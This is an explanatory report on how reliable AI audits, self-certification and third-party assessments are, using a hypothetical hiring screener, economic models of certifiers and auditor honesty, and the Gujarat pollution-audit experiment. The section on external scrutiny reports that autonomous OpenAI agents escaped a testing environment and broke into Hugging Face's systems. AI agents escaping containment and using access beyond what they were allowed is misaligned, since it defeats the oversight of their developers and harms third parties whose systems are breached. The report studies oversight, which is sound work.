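# The reliability of audits and self-certification for AI systems

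## What the different kinds of assessment are

An assessment of an AI system is an attempt to find out whether the system, or the company behind it, meets some expectation of safety, fairness or performance. Customers want one before they buy, regulators before or after a product goes on sale, and insurers to price a risk. The company can assess itself, hire someone else to do it, or submit to an examination required by law. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group in Washington, reviewed the policy proposals in September 2026. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models, government approval before release, and outside assessors who work within AI companies.

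A hypothetical hiring tool makes the differences easier to see. A software vendor sells a screener, a program that scores job applications from 0 to 100. Employers choose a cut-off, and recruiters see only the applications above it. The vendor tells customers that the screener treats men and women alike. A supermarket chain buys it and uses it to screen 40,000 applications a year.

### Accountability and its four parts

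*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This meaning is narrower than the one common in politics, where the word is often little more than a term of praise. Applied to AI assessment, the definition has four parts: a standard, information about whether the firm or system meets it, a judge, and a consequence. For the screener, the standard might be that women pass at no less than 90% of the rate for men, and the information would be the two pass rates. The judge could be a labour inspectorate or the supermarket's purchasing department, and the consequence could be a fine or a cancelled contract.

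Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Some consider reporting and debate enough, but Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions makes the difference between "non-committal provision of information and being held to account". Sanctions need only be possible, however, and the body that judges need not be the one that imposes them. National audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their own recommendations, but parliaments put pressure on ministers, who put pressure on the agencies. An AI auditor that cannot impose fines may therefore still contribute to accountability if its findings reach someone who can act on them.

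A report can be accurate without any of this. Suppose a consultant correctly finds that 20% of men and 13% of women clear the screener's cut-off. The ratio is 65%, far below the standard. If only the vendor receives the report under the contract, the vendor can file it away and keep selling the screener. Publishing the report may not solve the problem because, as Bovens points out, transparency need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Conversely, an inspectorate that can impose heavy fines but measures poorly will punish the wrong vendors.

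External scrutiny can be limited even after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The breach also fell outside the narrow class of incidents that California requires developers to report, so officials had nothing to assess under that law.

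### Who assesses, and on whose terms

Papers use different names for the same arrangement. Suppose the vendor pays a consultancy to examine the screener. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a convention under which this can count as a third-party audit, because an ostensibly independent body does the work. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would class it as a second-party audit and keeps "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call the consultancy an "external" auditor and uses "third parties" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the firm has not hired. Raji and colleagues conclude that the institutional details deserve more attention than the label. The broadest usage is probably the safest. It counts any evaluation by an outside body as a third-party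 assessment, whoever pays for it and whether or not it follows a fixed standard, so the term does not imply independence.

Self-assessment is a developer's or user's own evaluation of its system or practices. For example, the vendor's engineers might run last year's applications through the screener and compare the pass rates. Nobody has better access to the system than they do, and *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for CDT, says such access makes risk management more thorough and creates a paper trail for later scrutiny. The problem is that they also have incentives to go easy on the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on companies' internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a product can launch on time.

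In self-certification, the vendor formally declares, based on its own tests, that the screener meets a named standard. The declaration adds no new measurements. A false declaration can expose the vendor to a penalty, but only where a penalty exists and somebody checks.

A hired outsider may look for trouble that the vendor never considered, such as low scores for applicants who took time off to raise children. How freely the outsider can work depends on the contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from such contracts. The company offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. This review can be fairly harmless. METR (2025),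 a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's review of one of its posts led it to remove a reference to an unpublished draft but did not change its conclusions. Raji and colleagues are warier. They cite the consultancy ORCAA's assessment of HireVue, which sells hiring tools, as a sign that a company can distort a consultant's work when it controls publication.

An audit is a third-party assessment against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. If the criterion is 90%, a result of 65% is a failure, and the auditor cannot describe it as progress. Under the client-pays model, the vendor chooses and pays its auditor. This allows auditor shopping, in which the vendor approaches several assessors and uses or publishes only the most favourable result. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT thinks it is probably too narrow to change employers'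 behaviour much.

Governments also test AI systems. An inspectorate with the right legal powers could demand the screener's logs from both the vendor and the supermarket. Testing of the most capable general-purpose models has depended more on agreements with frontier developers, the companies that train them. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. Official testers can miss problems too. For years the US standards agency regularly tested facial recognition products without measuring differences between demographic groups, so it overlooked much higher error rates for Asian and African American people. Raji and colleagues credit Gender Shades, an outside audit, with prompting the agency to measure these differences.

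Researchers and journalists can also test a product without the developer's consent. A reporter could send the supermarket pairs of applications that differ only in the first name, and count the replies. She needs no contract and can publish whatever she finds. But she sees only the replies, not the screener's scores, so she cannot tell whether the screener or a recruiter turned an applicant away. This approach works best for AI models that anyone can download. The record of evaluations alongside METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels METR's tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "no company involvement", and most of the others "partnership".

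The usual terms are as follows, though particular contracts and laws depart from them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What access the assessor gets | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The firm | The firm | The firm | Potentially everything | The firm |
| Self-certification | The firm, which uses its own staff | The firm | The author of the standard; the firm decides how to check | Potentially everything | The firm publishes the declaration and usually keeps the evidence |
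| Hired outsider | The firm | Usually the firm, in money or free use; some assessors decline payment | Negotiation between the two | Whatever the contract grants | Often the firm, through a right of approval |
| Audit against criteria | The firm under client-pays; otherwise a regulator or other body | Usually the firm; sometimes the public | The author of the criteria | Whatever the law or contract guarantees | The law, where it requires publication; otherwise mostly the firm |
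| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | The agency, or negotiation where testing is voluntary | Whatever the law compels or the developer agrees to | The agency, within confidentiality rules |
| Testing without consent | The testers themselves | Their employer or funder | The testers | What any customer or applicant can reach | The testers |

Embedded evaluation is a recent form of assessment by hired or invited outsiders, who work inside a developer with access close to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, names four organisations for a pilot. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the company presents the pilot as part of its commitments under a White House accord. One of the four organisations is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*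 (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. Whether the pilot counts as embedded evaluation is disputed. One researcher told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can see the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees.

Under any of these arrangements, the questions can be broad or narrow. Bogen orders inquiries from the exploratory ("whom might this screener harm?") to the specific ("is the ratio of pass rates at least 90%?"), and treats this ordering as largely separate from how independent the assessor is. A narrow self-assessment can be useful, and a very independent inquiry can be open-ended. A specific question allows a clear pass or fail, but only a broad one is likely to reveal that the screener also marks down applicants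 with foreign diplomas.

### Behaviour, practices and claims

Assessors could examine the screener's measured behaviour, the vendor's practices, or whether what the vendor tells people is true. A pass on one is weak evidence about the others, and even a pass on behaviour can give a false impression of how the screener behaves.

The demographic parity gap is a common measure of fairness. Goyal and colleagues define it as the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, ignoring the sign. Suppose the screener's scores follow a bell curve for each sex, with an average of 50 for both but a standard deviation of 12 for men and 10 for women. The gap is zero, and at a cut-off of 50, half of each group passes. But at a cut-off of 70, about 4.8% of men and 2.3% of women pass, so women pass at less than half the men's rate. An assessor who tested only the average would have cleared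 a tool that fails badly when the supermarket uses it. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means treating a part, or a simplified picture, as if it were enough to assess the whole.

An assessment can also examine the vendor's practices, such as whether anyone retests the screener after an update, who can stop a release, and what happens to complaints. A good test result doesn't cover these practices, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Good procedures don't guarantee that the tool will work well either, since a vendor can hold every scheduled review, keep full minutes, and still ship a tool that rejects too many women.

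A claim can be true and nearly worthless. "An independent firm tested our screener for bias" is true even if the firm found bias. A claim of equal pass rates may be true of a tool that scores people at random and so doesn't help an employer choose staff. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, which advertised 100% accuracy across demographic groups under a civil-liberties organisation's test method. Even if the claim were true, it would not address the lawsuits over how the company obtained its photographs of faces. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' claims and also evaluate systems and practices against outside standards.

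The three objects also require different evidence. Assessing practices takes documents and interviews. For measured fairness, the number of cases often matters more than seeing how the model works. If 20% of each group passes and an auditor sees 50 applications from each, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 8 percentage points, which is larger than the 7-point gap the consultant found. With 5,000 applications from each group, it falls to 0.8 points.

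Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different fairness gaps, then varied how much of each model an automated auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing program was. Data and computing power improved the auditor's estimates more than access did. But access to the model's internal layers was decisive in another experiment, where the auditor had to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. These were small simulated systems, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to large ones. The results suggest that the screener's auditor mainly needs more applications if it trusts the vendor to relay honest scores, but otherwise needs to see inside the model. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier systems had only "black-box" access,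 meaning that they could send inputs and read outputs but not see inside.

### How often reports are wrong, and what follows from them

The worth of any of these arrangements turns on two questions: how often are its reports wrong, and does anything follow from them?

The error that most concerns the public is the false pass, a report that a system meets a standard when it does not. A false-pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. Suppose 20 of 100 hiring tools fail the standard, and auditors pass 15 of those along with all 80 that meet it. False passes are then 15% of all the tools, about 16% of the passes, and 75% of the tools that fail the standard. A buyer looking at a certificate needs the 16% figure, while a regulator who wants to know whether auditors catch offenders needs the 75% figure.

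Measuring either figure requires a way to learn the truth independently of the auditor. One method is the backcheck, in which another party repeats the measurement unannounced. The mix of firms seeking certification also matters. If a certificate is easy to obtain, less trustworthy firms may be more likely to seek it, a problem called adverse selection, and certified firms could then be worse on average than uncertified ones.

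After an assessment, a regulator may impose a fine, the supermarket may drop the screener, or the vendor may repair it. Nothing may happen either, and outsiders can find it hard to learn why. Some rules let the firm decide whether they apply to it, which creates the problem of null compliance, where a missing audit cannot be called a violation. Someone who found no audit for the supermarket would not know whether it had broken the law or decided that the law did not apply.

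## What economic theory predicts about certificates and paid certifiers

A certificate helps a buyer if certified systems are more likely to be safe than uncertified ones. That depends on how often safe and unsafe systems obtain certificates. Economists have long studied how sellers' and certifiers' incentives affect those rates, mostly with models of bonds, used cars or consumer goods. These models apply to AI systems to the extent that the vendor knows more than the buyer and the assessor works for a fee.

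### When a certificate carries information

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derives the basic condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(safe | certified) = P(certified | safe) × P(safe) / P(certified)

The certificate should raise the buyer's confidence, so the left side must exceed P(safe). Dividing both sides by P(safe) shows that P(certified | safe) must then exceed P(certified). But P(certified) is just an average of the rates for safe and unsafe systems, weighted by how common each kind is. The rate for safe systems can exceed that average only if it exceeds the rate for unsafe ones:

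P(certified | safe) > P(certified | unsafe)

Suppose 10% of hiring tools are unsafe, and certifiers approve 95% of the safe tools and 60% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 tools, 855 safe and 60 unsafe ones are certified, so a buyer who insists on a certificate reduces the risk of getting an unsafe tool only from 10% to 6.6%. The absence of a certificate is much more informative in this example, since 40 of the 85 uncertified tools (47%) are unsafe.

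These rates also depend on who applies. If the same assessor still passes 95% of the safe tools and 60% of the unsafe tools it assesses, but only 40% of safe vendors apply and 90% of unsafe ones do, then 342 safe and 54 unsafe tools get certificates. Of the certified tools, 13.6% are unsafe, compared with 7.6% of the uncertified ones. Because of adverse selection, certified tools are more likely to be unsafe than uncertified ones, even though the assessor passes safe tools at a higher rate. Edelman found this pattern among websites with privacy seals from the company TRUSTe.

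Buyers should learn to ignore such a certificate, and vendors should then stop paying for it. Edelman offers two reasons why it might survive. Some buyers may learn slowly and judge the certificate by the firms that held it in earlier years, so reputable early members lend credibility to worse ones that join later. Other buyers may never learn, and the certificate stays profitable if there are enough of them relative to its price.

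### What silence should reveal

According to a well-known argument in economics, buyers could do without compulsory audits because a firm's silence would reveal that its product is bad. Imagine five vendors whose screeners pass women at 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the rate for men. Each vendor knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay more for a higher ratio. If nobody discloses, buyers assume the average, 80%, so the two best vendors gain by publishing their figures. The average among the silent vendors is then 70%, so the vendor at 80% publishes too. The average falls to 65%, and the vendor at 70% publishes. Buyers can then infer that the last silent vendor has the worst screener. Economists call this process unravelling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, credits the result to Grossman and Milgrom.

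*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a short proof that a rational buyer's estimates must equal the truth. A seller can always show all its evidence, so it never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with an estimate below the truth. The buyer's estimates are also correct on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high.

Cheap disclosure is one of eight assumptions that Dranove and Jin list behind this result. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and a certificate costs 10. A vendor at the threshold of disclosure, with quality x, earns the same with a certificate (x − 10) as without one (x/2, the price of an uncertified tool). The threshold is therefore 20, and vendors below it don't disclose. If the certificate costs 30, the threshold rises to 60, and buyers can't tell an uncertified tool with a quality of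 5 from one with a quality of 55. Expensive audits may thus leave many decent tools uncertified. However, Dranove and Jin cite a result by Jovanovic that when cost is the only obstacle to disclosure, making it compulsory leads society to spend too much on it.

Disclosure must also be verifiable. The salesman in Milgrom's model can hide data but cannot misreport them, and the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A vendor's own summary of its tests rarely meets that standard. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few results, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes the unreported results are no better than the worst one he sees, but he learns less. A vendor that ran 40 fairness tests could similarly publish only the best five, all reported accurately.

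The argument also holds only if the audience treats silence as bad news. Dranove and Jin suggest that hospitals can keep poor scores quiet partly because patients stubbornly believe their own doctors are above average. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how people respond to silence in a simple game where some players held information and others had to guess it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many of the guessers were not sceptical enough about what they didn't see, at least without repeated feedback. The informed players judged the guessers accurately on average, which suggests that they withheld bad news because they expected it to work. A supermarket chain that buys a hiring tool every few years gets little such feedback.

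Finally, buyers must be sure that the firm has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. Suppose half of all screeners are fair, and a vendor's test gives a clear answer 80% of the time. Of 100 vendors, 40 get good results and publish them. The 40 with bad results stay silent, as do the 20 with inconclusive results, 10 of whom have fair screeners. A silent vendor therefore has a 17% chance of having a fair screener, and vendors that know their screeners are unfair benefit because buyers can't tell them apart from those with inconclusive results. If tests are inconclusive 60% of the time, the chance rises to 37.5%.

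The less buyers expect vendors to know, the safer it is for vendors to say nothing, so vendors may prefer not to find out. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a duty to disclose leads sellers to investigate less, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish them. Null compliance similarly makes it safer for employers to say nothing.

### Why an honest certifier may reveal little

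Vendors that cannot prove their quality themselves may turn to a certifier. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) considers certifiers that never lie but can choose how much to reveal. In a range of settings, a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

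The earlier market, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, shows how this can happen when testing costs nothing and the certifier charges everyone the same fee. If the certificate states the exact quality, the most profitable fee is 25. Vendors above 50 pay it, and the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per vendor in the market. If the certificate states only that the tool has passed a check that every tool can pass, buyers learn nothing from it. But if they assume the worst of any tool without a certificate, all vendors need one. Certified tools then sell for the average quality, 50, and the certifier can charge almost that much, so it earns nearly four times as much as before.

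The flat fee matters here. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) finds that a certifier that can set a different price for each certificate earns the most by revealing everything. But such pricing would be an awkward remedy for AI audits, since an assessor who earns more from a better grade has a reason to award it.

*Coarse Grades* shows that pass/fail grading can inform the public more than exact scores do, because it attracts mediocre firms that would otherwise not apply. These firms benefit from sharing a grade with better ones, and the information gained from their participation can outweigh the detail lost. A pass/fail label is therefore weak evidence that a certifier is lax. The passing standard and the number of applicants are better indicators.

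### Shopping for the best report

Even when assessors are honest, vendors may mislead buyers by commissioning several reports and publishing only the best. Suppose each assessor wrongly clears an unsafe screener 20% of the time, independently of the others. If a vendor commissions three reports on an unsafe screener, all three assessors catch the problem with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so the vendor has a 49% chance of at least one pass. With five assessors the chance is 67%.

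This example again assumes that 10% of tools are unsafe and that each assessor clears 95% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, if every vendor commissions one report, 2.3% of the tools with a published pass are unsafe. If every vendor commissions three and publishes the best, the share rises to 5.1%, although no assessor has lied or lowered its standards. Assessors with similar methods probably make similar mistakes, in which case an unsafe tool's chance of at least one pass in three reports is between 20% and 49%.

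Numerical scores have the same problem. If three unbiased estimates of a screener's pass ratio each have a standard error of 5 percentage points, the highest will on average be about 4 points too high. Dranove and Jin cite work by Skreta and Veldkamp, who argue that selective publication can bias published credit ratings even if every agency's estimates are unbiased.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) adds strategic behaviour by the agencies. In its model, a company that issues bonds sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for its publication. Some investors understand that a missing rating may be one the company chose not to publish, while naive investors take published ratings at face value. If agencies are equally honest in both cases, two agencies can serve investors worse than one, because the second gives the company another chance at a good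 rating.

They propose requiring issuers to pay before seeing the rating and requiring every rating to be published. The agency then gains nothing from giving a favourable rating, and the issuer can't hide an unfavourable one. But an agency with a guaranteed fee may do less work. In a later version, Bolton, Shapiro and Freixas also call for oversight of the agencies' methods, which might help with this.

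Publishing rejections may also have drawbacks. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) studies sellers who first approach a demanding certifier and then, if it turns them down, an easier one. When rejections are secret, buyers suspect that anyone with the easier certificate has failed elsewhere. This stigma encourages sellers to try the demanding certifier first. Compulsory transparency about rejections benefits sellers but leaves buyers less informed, probably because a seller with no rejections can go straight to the easier certifier without arousing suspicion. However, the certifiers in this model don't make random errors, so a seller can't get a false pass by trying repeatedly. AI assessments have noisy results, so the case for publishing every commissioned report seems stronger for them.

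### When lying pays

An auditor may also pass a system that it knows to be unsafe. Let g be the auditor's gain from the false pass, such as the client's next contract. Let d be the probability that the lie comes to light, and L the loss if it does, including fines and lost business. The expected payoff from lying is g − d × L. An auditor that cares only about money will therefore report honestly if:

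d × L > g

If a false pass is worth $50,000 to an auditor and one in twenty is detected, the penalty must exceed $1 million to deter auditors from issuing them. A small auditing firm may not have $1 million to lose, so a regulator would have to raise the chance of detection or reduce the gain. The next section describes a field trial that tested this kind of change with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

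Bolton and colleagues derive a version of this condition for rating agencies. In their model, g is the fee, which the agency receives only for a favourable rating, and L is the value of its future profits. Detection happens when a bond defaults, and the model assumes that investors can then tell whether the agency knowingly inflated the rating. When more investors are naive, a good rating is worth more to the issuer, so the agency can charge a higher fee and has more reason to lie. The model therefore predicts more inflated ratings in booms, when investors are less careful and defaults are rarer.

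A default is a public event, but a biased hiring tool may never cause one, since each rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. So d could be very low for AI audits unless somebody repeats the measurements.

Auditors often argue that their reputation keeps them honest. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, works out what this would take. One new seller arrives in each period, with quality somewhere between 0 and 1. Buyers learn the true quality after purchase and never again trust a certifier that has lied. The certifier charges a fee p for an honest test, which costs it c. Sellers with quality below 2p don't find the test worthwhile and can sell uncertified at a price of p. Such a seller would pay a bribe of up to 1 − p for a false certificate of top quality, which would let it sell at a price of 1. Strausz's condition for honesty amounts to:

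λ(1 − p) ≤ (1 − 2p)(p − c) × δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the value of the bribe to the certifier, including a factor λ that is 1 for cash and lower for less efficient favours. The right side is the present value of future profits from honest work. It equals the average profit per period multiplied by a factor that depends on δ, the value today of $1 earned next period. With a fee of 0.25, costless tests and cash bribes, the bribe is worth 0.75 and honest work earns an average of 0.125 per period. Future business must then be worth at least six periods' profit, which requires δ to be at least 0.86.

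The fee for honest certification therefore can't be too low. For some values of δ, it must exceed what a monopolist would otherwise charge. Competition also makes honesty harder to sustain. If two certifiers split the market at the same fee, each has half as much future business to lose, so δ in the example must be at least 0.92. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly.

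The model also gives a reason to trust an outside certifier more than a seller's own declaration. If ten sellers take turns, each returns to the market only every tenth period, so it benefits slowly from a good reputation. Its own declaration is credible only if δ is at least 0.96. A certifier that serves all ten has business to lose in every period, but can collect a bribe from only one seller at a time.

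Strausz applies this reasoning to the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The law separated auditing from consulting, which may have made auditors less honest by reducing their future profits. But consulting contracts are also a convenient way to reward an auditor for a false pass, so the law could have made auditors more or less honest overall.

These results rest on an optimistic assumption about how often buyers discover lies. If buyers discover only one lie in ten, the future business in the example must be worth 60 periods' profit instead of six to deter lying. Reputation can also encourage leniency when clients choose the auditor. Dranove and Jin mention car emissions inspectors, who may gain customers from a reputation for easy passes.

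Pollrich and Wagner find, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, that less precise certificates can also reduce a certifier's temptation to sell false certification. Such certificates narrow the difference in value between a good result and a bad one, so sellers will pay less for a false result. If the certifier's future profits are too small to keep it honest when grades are exact, vaguer grades may still keep it honest, and banning them could destroy the market.

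### Competition and who should pay

Other results are more favourable to competition and to the client-pays model. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the earlier example, a rival could offer the best vendors a certificate with their exact scores. As those vendors left, the average quality of those still holding the vague certificate would fall, giving the next-best vendors a reason to leave too.

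Lizzeri's conclusion about competition differs from those of Strausz and of Bolton and colleagues largely because the models make different assumptions. Lizzeri's certifiers may withhold information but cannot lie, while Strausz's can take bribes and the rating agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model can inflate ratings to win business. Competition is therefore more likely to help where outsiders can check whether certifiers are honest. AI assessment is probably closer at present to the models in which certifiers can be dishonest, because vendors often choose their assessors and outsiders have trouble detecting a false pass.

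Stahl and Strausz find that a market with good and bad products is more transparent when sellers pay for certification than when buyers do, although making buyers pay may seem an obvious way to remove the conflict of interest. If sellers pay, only those with good products buy certificates, so buyers learn something even from a missing one. If buyers pay, a missing certificate means only that nobody ordered a test. Sellers of bad products then sometimes charge the high price of a good one, and buyers test only some of the time, so some buyers overpay for bad products. The certifier also profits from buyers' uncertainty, so it sets its price to keep them as uncertain as possible.

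Buyer-paid certification can still be better for society if a subsidy brings its price below cost. Without a subsidy, certifiers who charge buyers may also struggle to stay in business. Dranove and Jin cite Durbin's argument that fewer people buy a guidebook because they can learn much of its content from prices or from a long queue outside a restaurant.

Stahl and Strausz assume that certifiers are honest, which is the assumption most in doubt for AI audits. They defend leaving out dishonesty by pointing out that a seller with a bad product would like to bribe the certifier regardless of who pays the fee. This is true, but an auditor that depends on the seller for its next contract has a reason to favor the seller even without a bribe. Their comparison is therefore better evidence about what buyers can infer from a missing certificate than about whether client-paid auditors tell the truth.

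Changing who pays also doesn't stop a seller from manipulating what the assessor sees. Stahl and Strausz give the example of Stiftung Warentest, a state-funded German product tester that used to order its test items directly from manufacturers. It began buying them off the shelf after noticing that manufacturers had tampered with the items they sent. An AI auditor could similarly test the version that customers use, but it would still depend on the vendor for training data and internal records.

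## What experiments show about auditors' honesty

To test whether auditors report honestly when they would lose more than they gain by lying, researchers need to check the reports against their own measurements. Pollution suits such a test because a second team can remeasure the same chimney. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, used this method in a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

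### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditor measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, then reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. It could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. If a plant submitted no audit, the regulator could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

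Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. So many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

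The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
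3. Staff from engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

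Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked plants under the old system. The auditors of these plants had no warning that this might happen, and the results didn't affect their pay.

### How many readings were false

The results for airborne dust show the problem most clearly. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as between 75% and 100% of it. Backchecks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Plants deliberately aiming just below the limit to save money would not explain the auditors' readings, because the backcheck readings would then have clustered there too.

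Duflo and colleagues then compared audits with backchecks across eight air and water pollutants. The last two rows below are calculated from their estimates, on the assumption that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
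| False passes as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| False passes as a share of readings over the limit | about 65% | about 14% |
| False passes as a share of reported passes | about 34% | about 8% |

The study's best-known figure, 29%, is a share of all the readings, including those from clean plants. Auditors under the old system hid about two of every three violations. The reform cut false passes by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still placed 39% of dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

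The figures for the old system may not hold exactly for the whole state, because the researchers chose many of the backchecked plants to cover auditors who worked under both systems. Plant staff also knew when the auditor was coming but not when the backcheckers were, so some plants may have run their filters only for the audit. This could explain part of the 29%, but it can't easily explain the clustering below the limit or how auditors could charge less than the measurements cost.

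### Why the same auditors reported differently

Random assignment made the two groups of plants similar, but the auditors had volunteered for the reformed system, and perhaps the more honest ones were more likely to volunteer. Some audit firms (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second) worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reformed system. The difference among all auditors was 15 points. Because the difference also appears within the same firms, the selection of auditors doesn't explain it. Higher income alone doesn't explain it either, since a firm could have spent the extra money on better work for all its clients.

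This comparison uses only what the auditors reported. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors' reports with the backchecks, in a much smaller sample, the improvement was 0.15 standard deviations and not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The evidence that these auditors reported more pollution under the reform is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reported more accurately. But plants in the reformed system were, if anything, cleaner, so it is hard to think of an honest reason for the same auditor to find more violations there.

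The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. There are some hints from two comparisons that the researchers did not randomise. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to its earlier trend, just as accuracy pay began. Auditors also seem to have reported more accurately on plants in the old system after a surprise backcheck at one of their clients.

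### Where pollution fell

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. This difference is partly due to a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it falls to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

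The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, probably because the regulator punished them most. Readings of up to 1.5 times the limit led to a closure warning or a power cut in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed the behaviour of plants that risked severe penalties, but had little effect on plants slightly over the limit, which could expect a letter or a citation.

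The reform also didn't increase the share of plants that submitted audits. In both groups, roughly 30% of plants submitted no audit each year, usually claiming that the rule did not cover them. This problem is close to null compliance, and better incentives for auditors can't solve it.

Gujarat adopted a version of the reform statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random so that neither auditors nor officials can choose, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, adds that auditors receive a fee set in advance. J-PAL gives no later figure for false reports, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted. Duflo and colleagues warned that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

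### Bias without intent

Some psychologists think auditors more often side with a client without noticing than knowingly invent readings. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. If so, penalties for fraud may do little, because these auditors don't believe they are committing any.

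*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether conflicts of interest bias judgment. The first involved 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five accounting cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined being the company's auditor approved its accounts 29% of the time on average, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor (p = 0.037).

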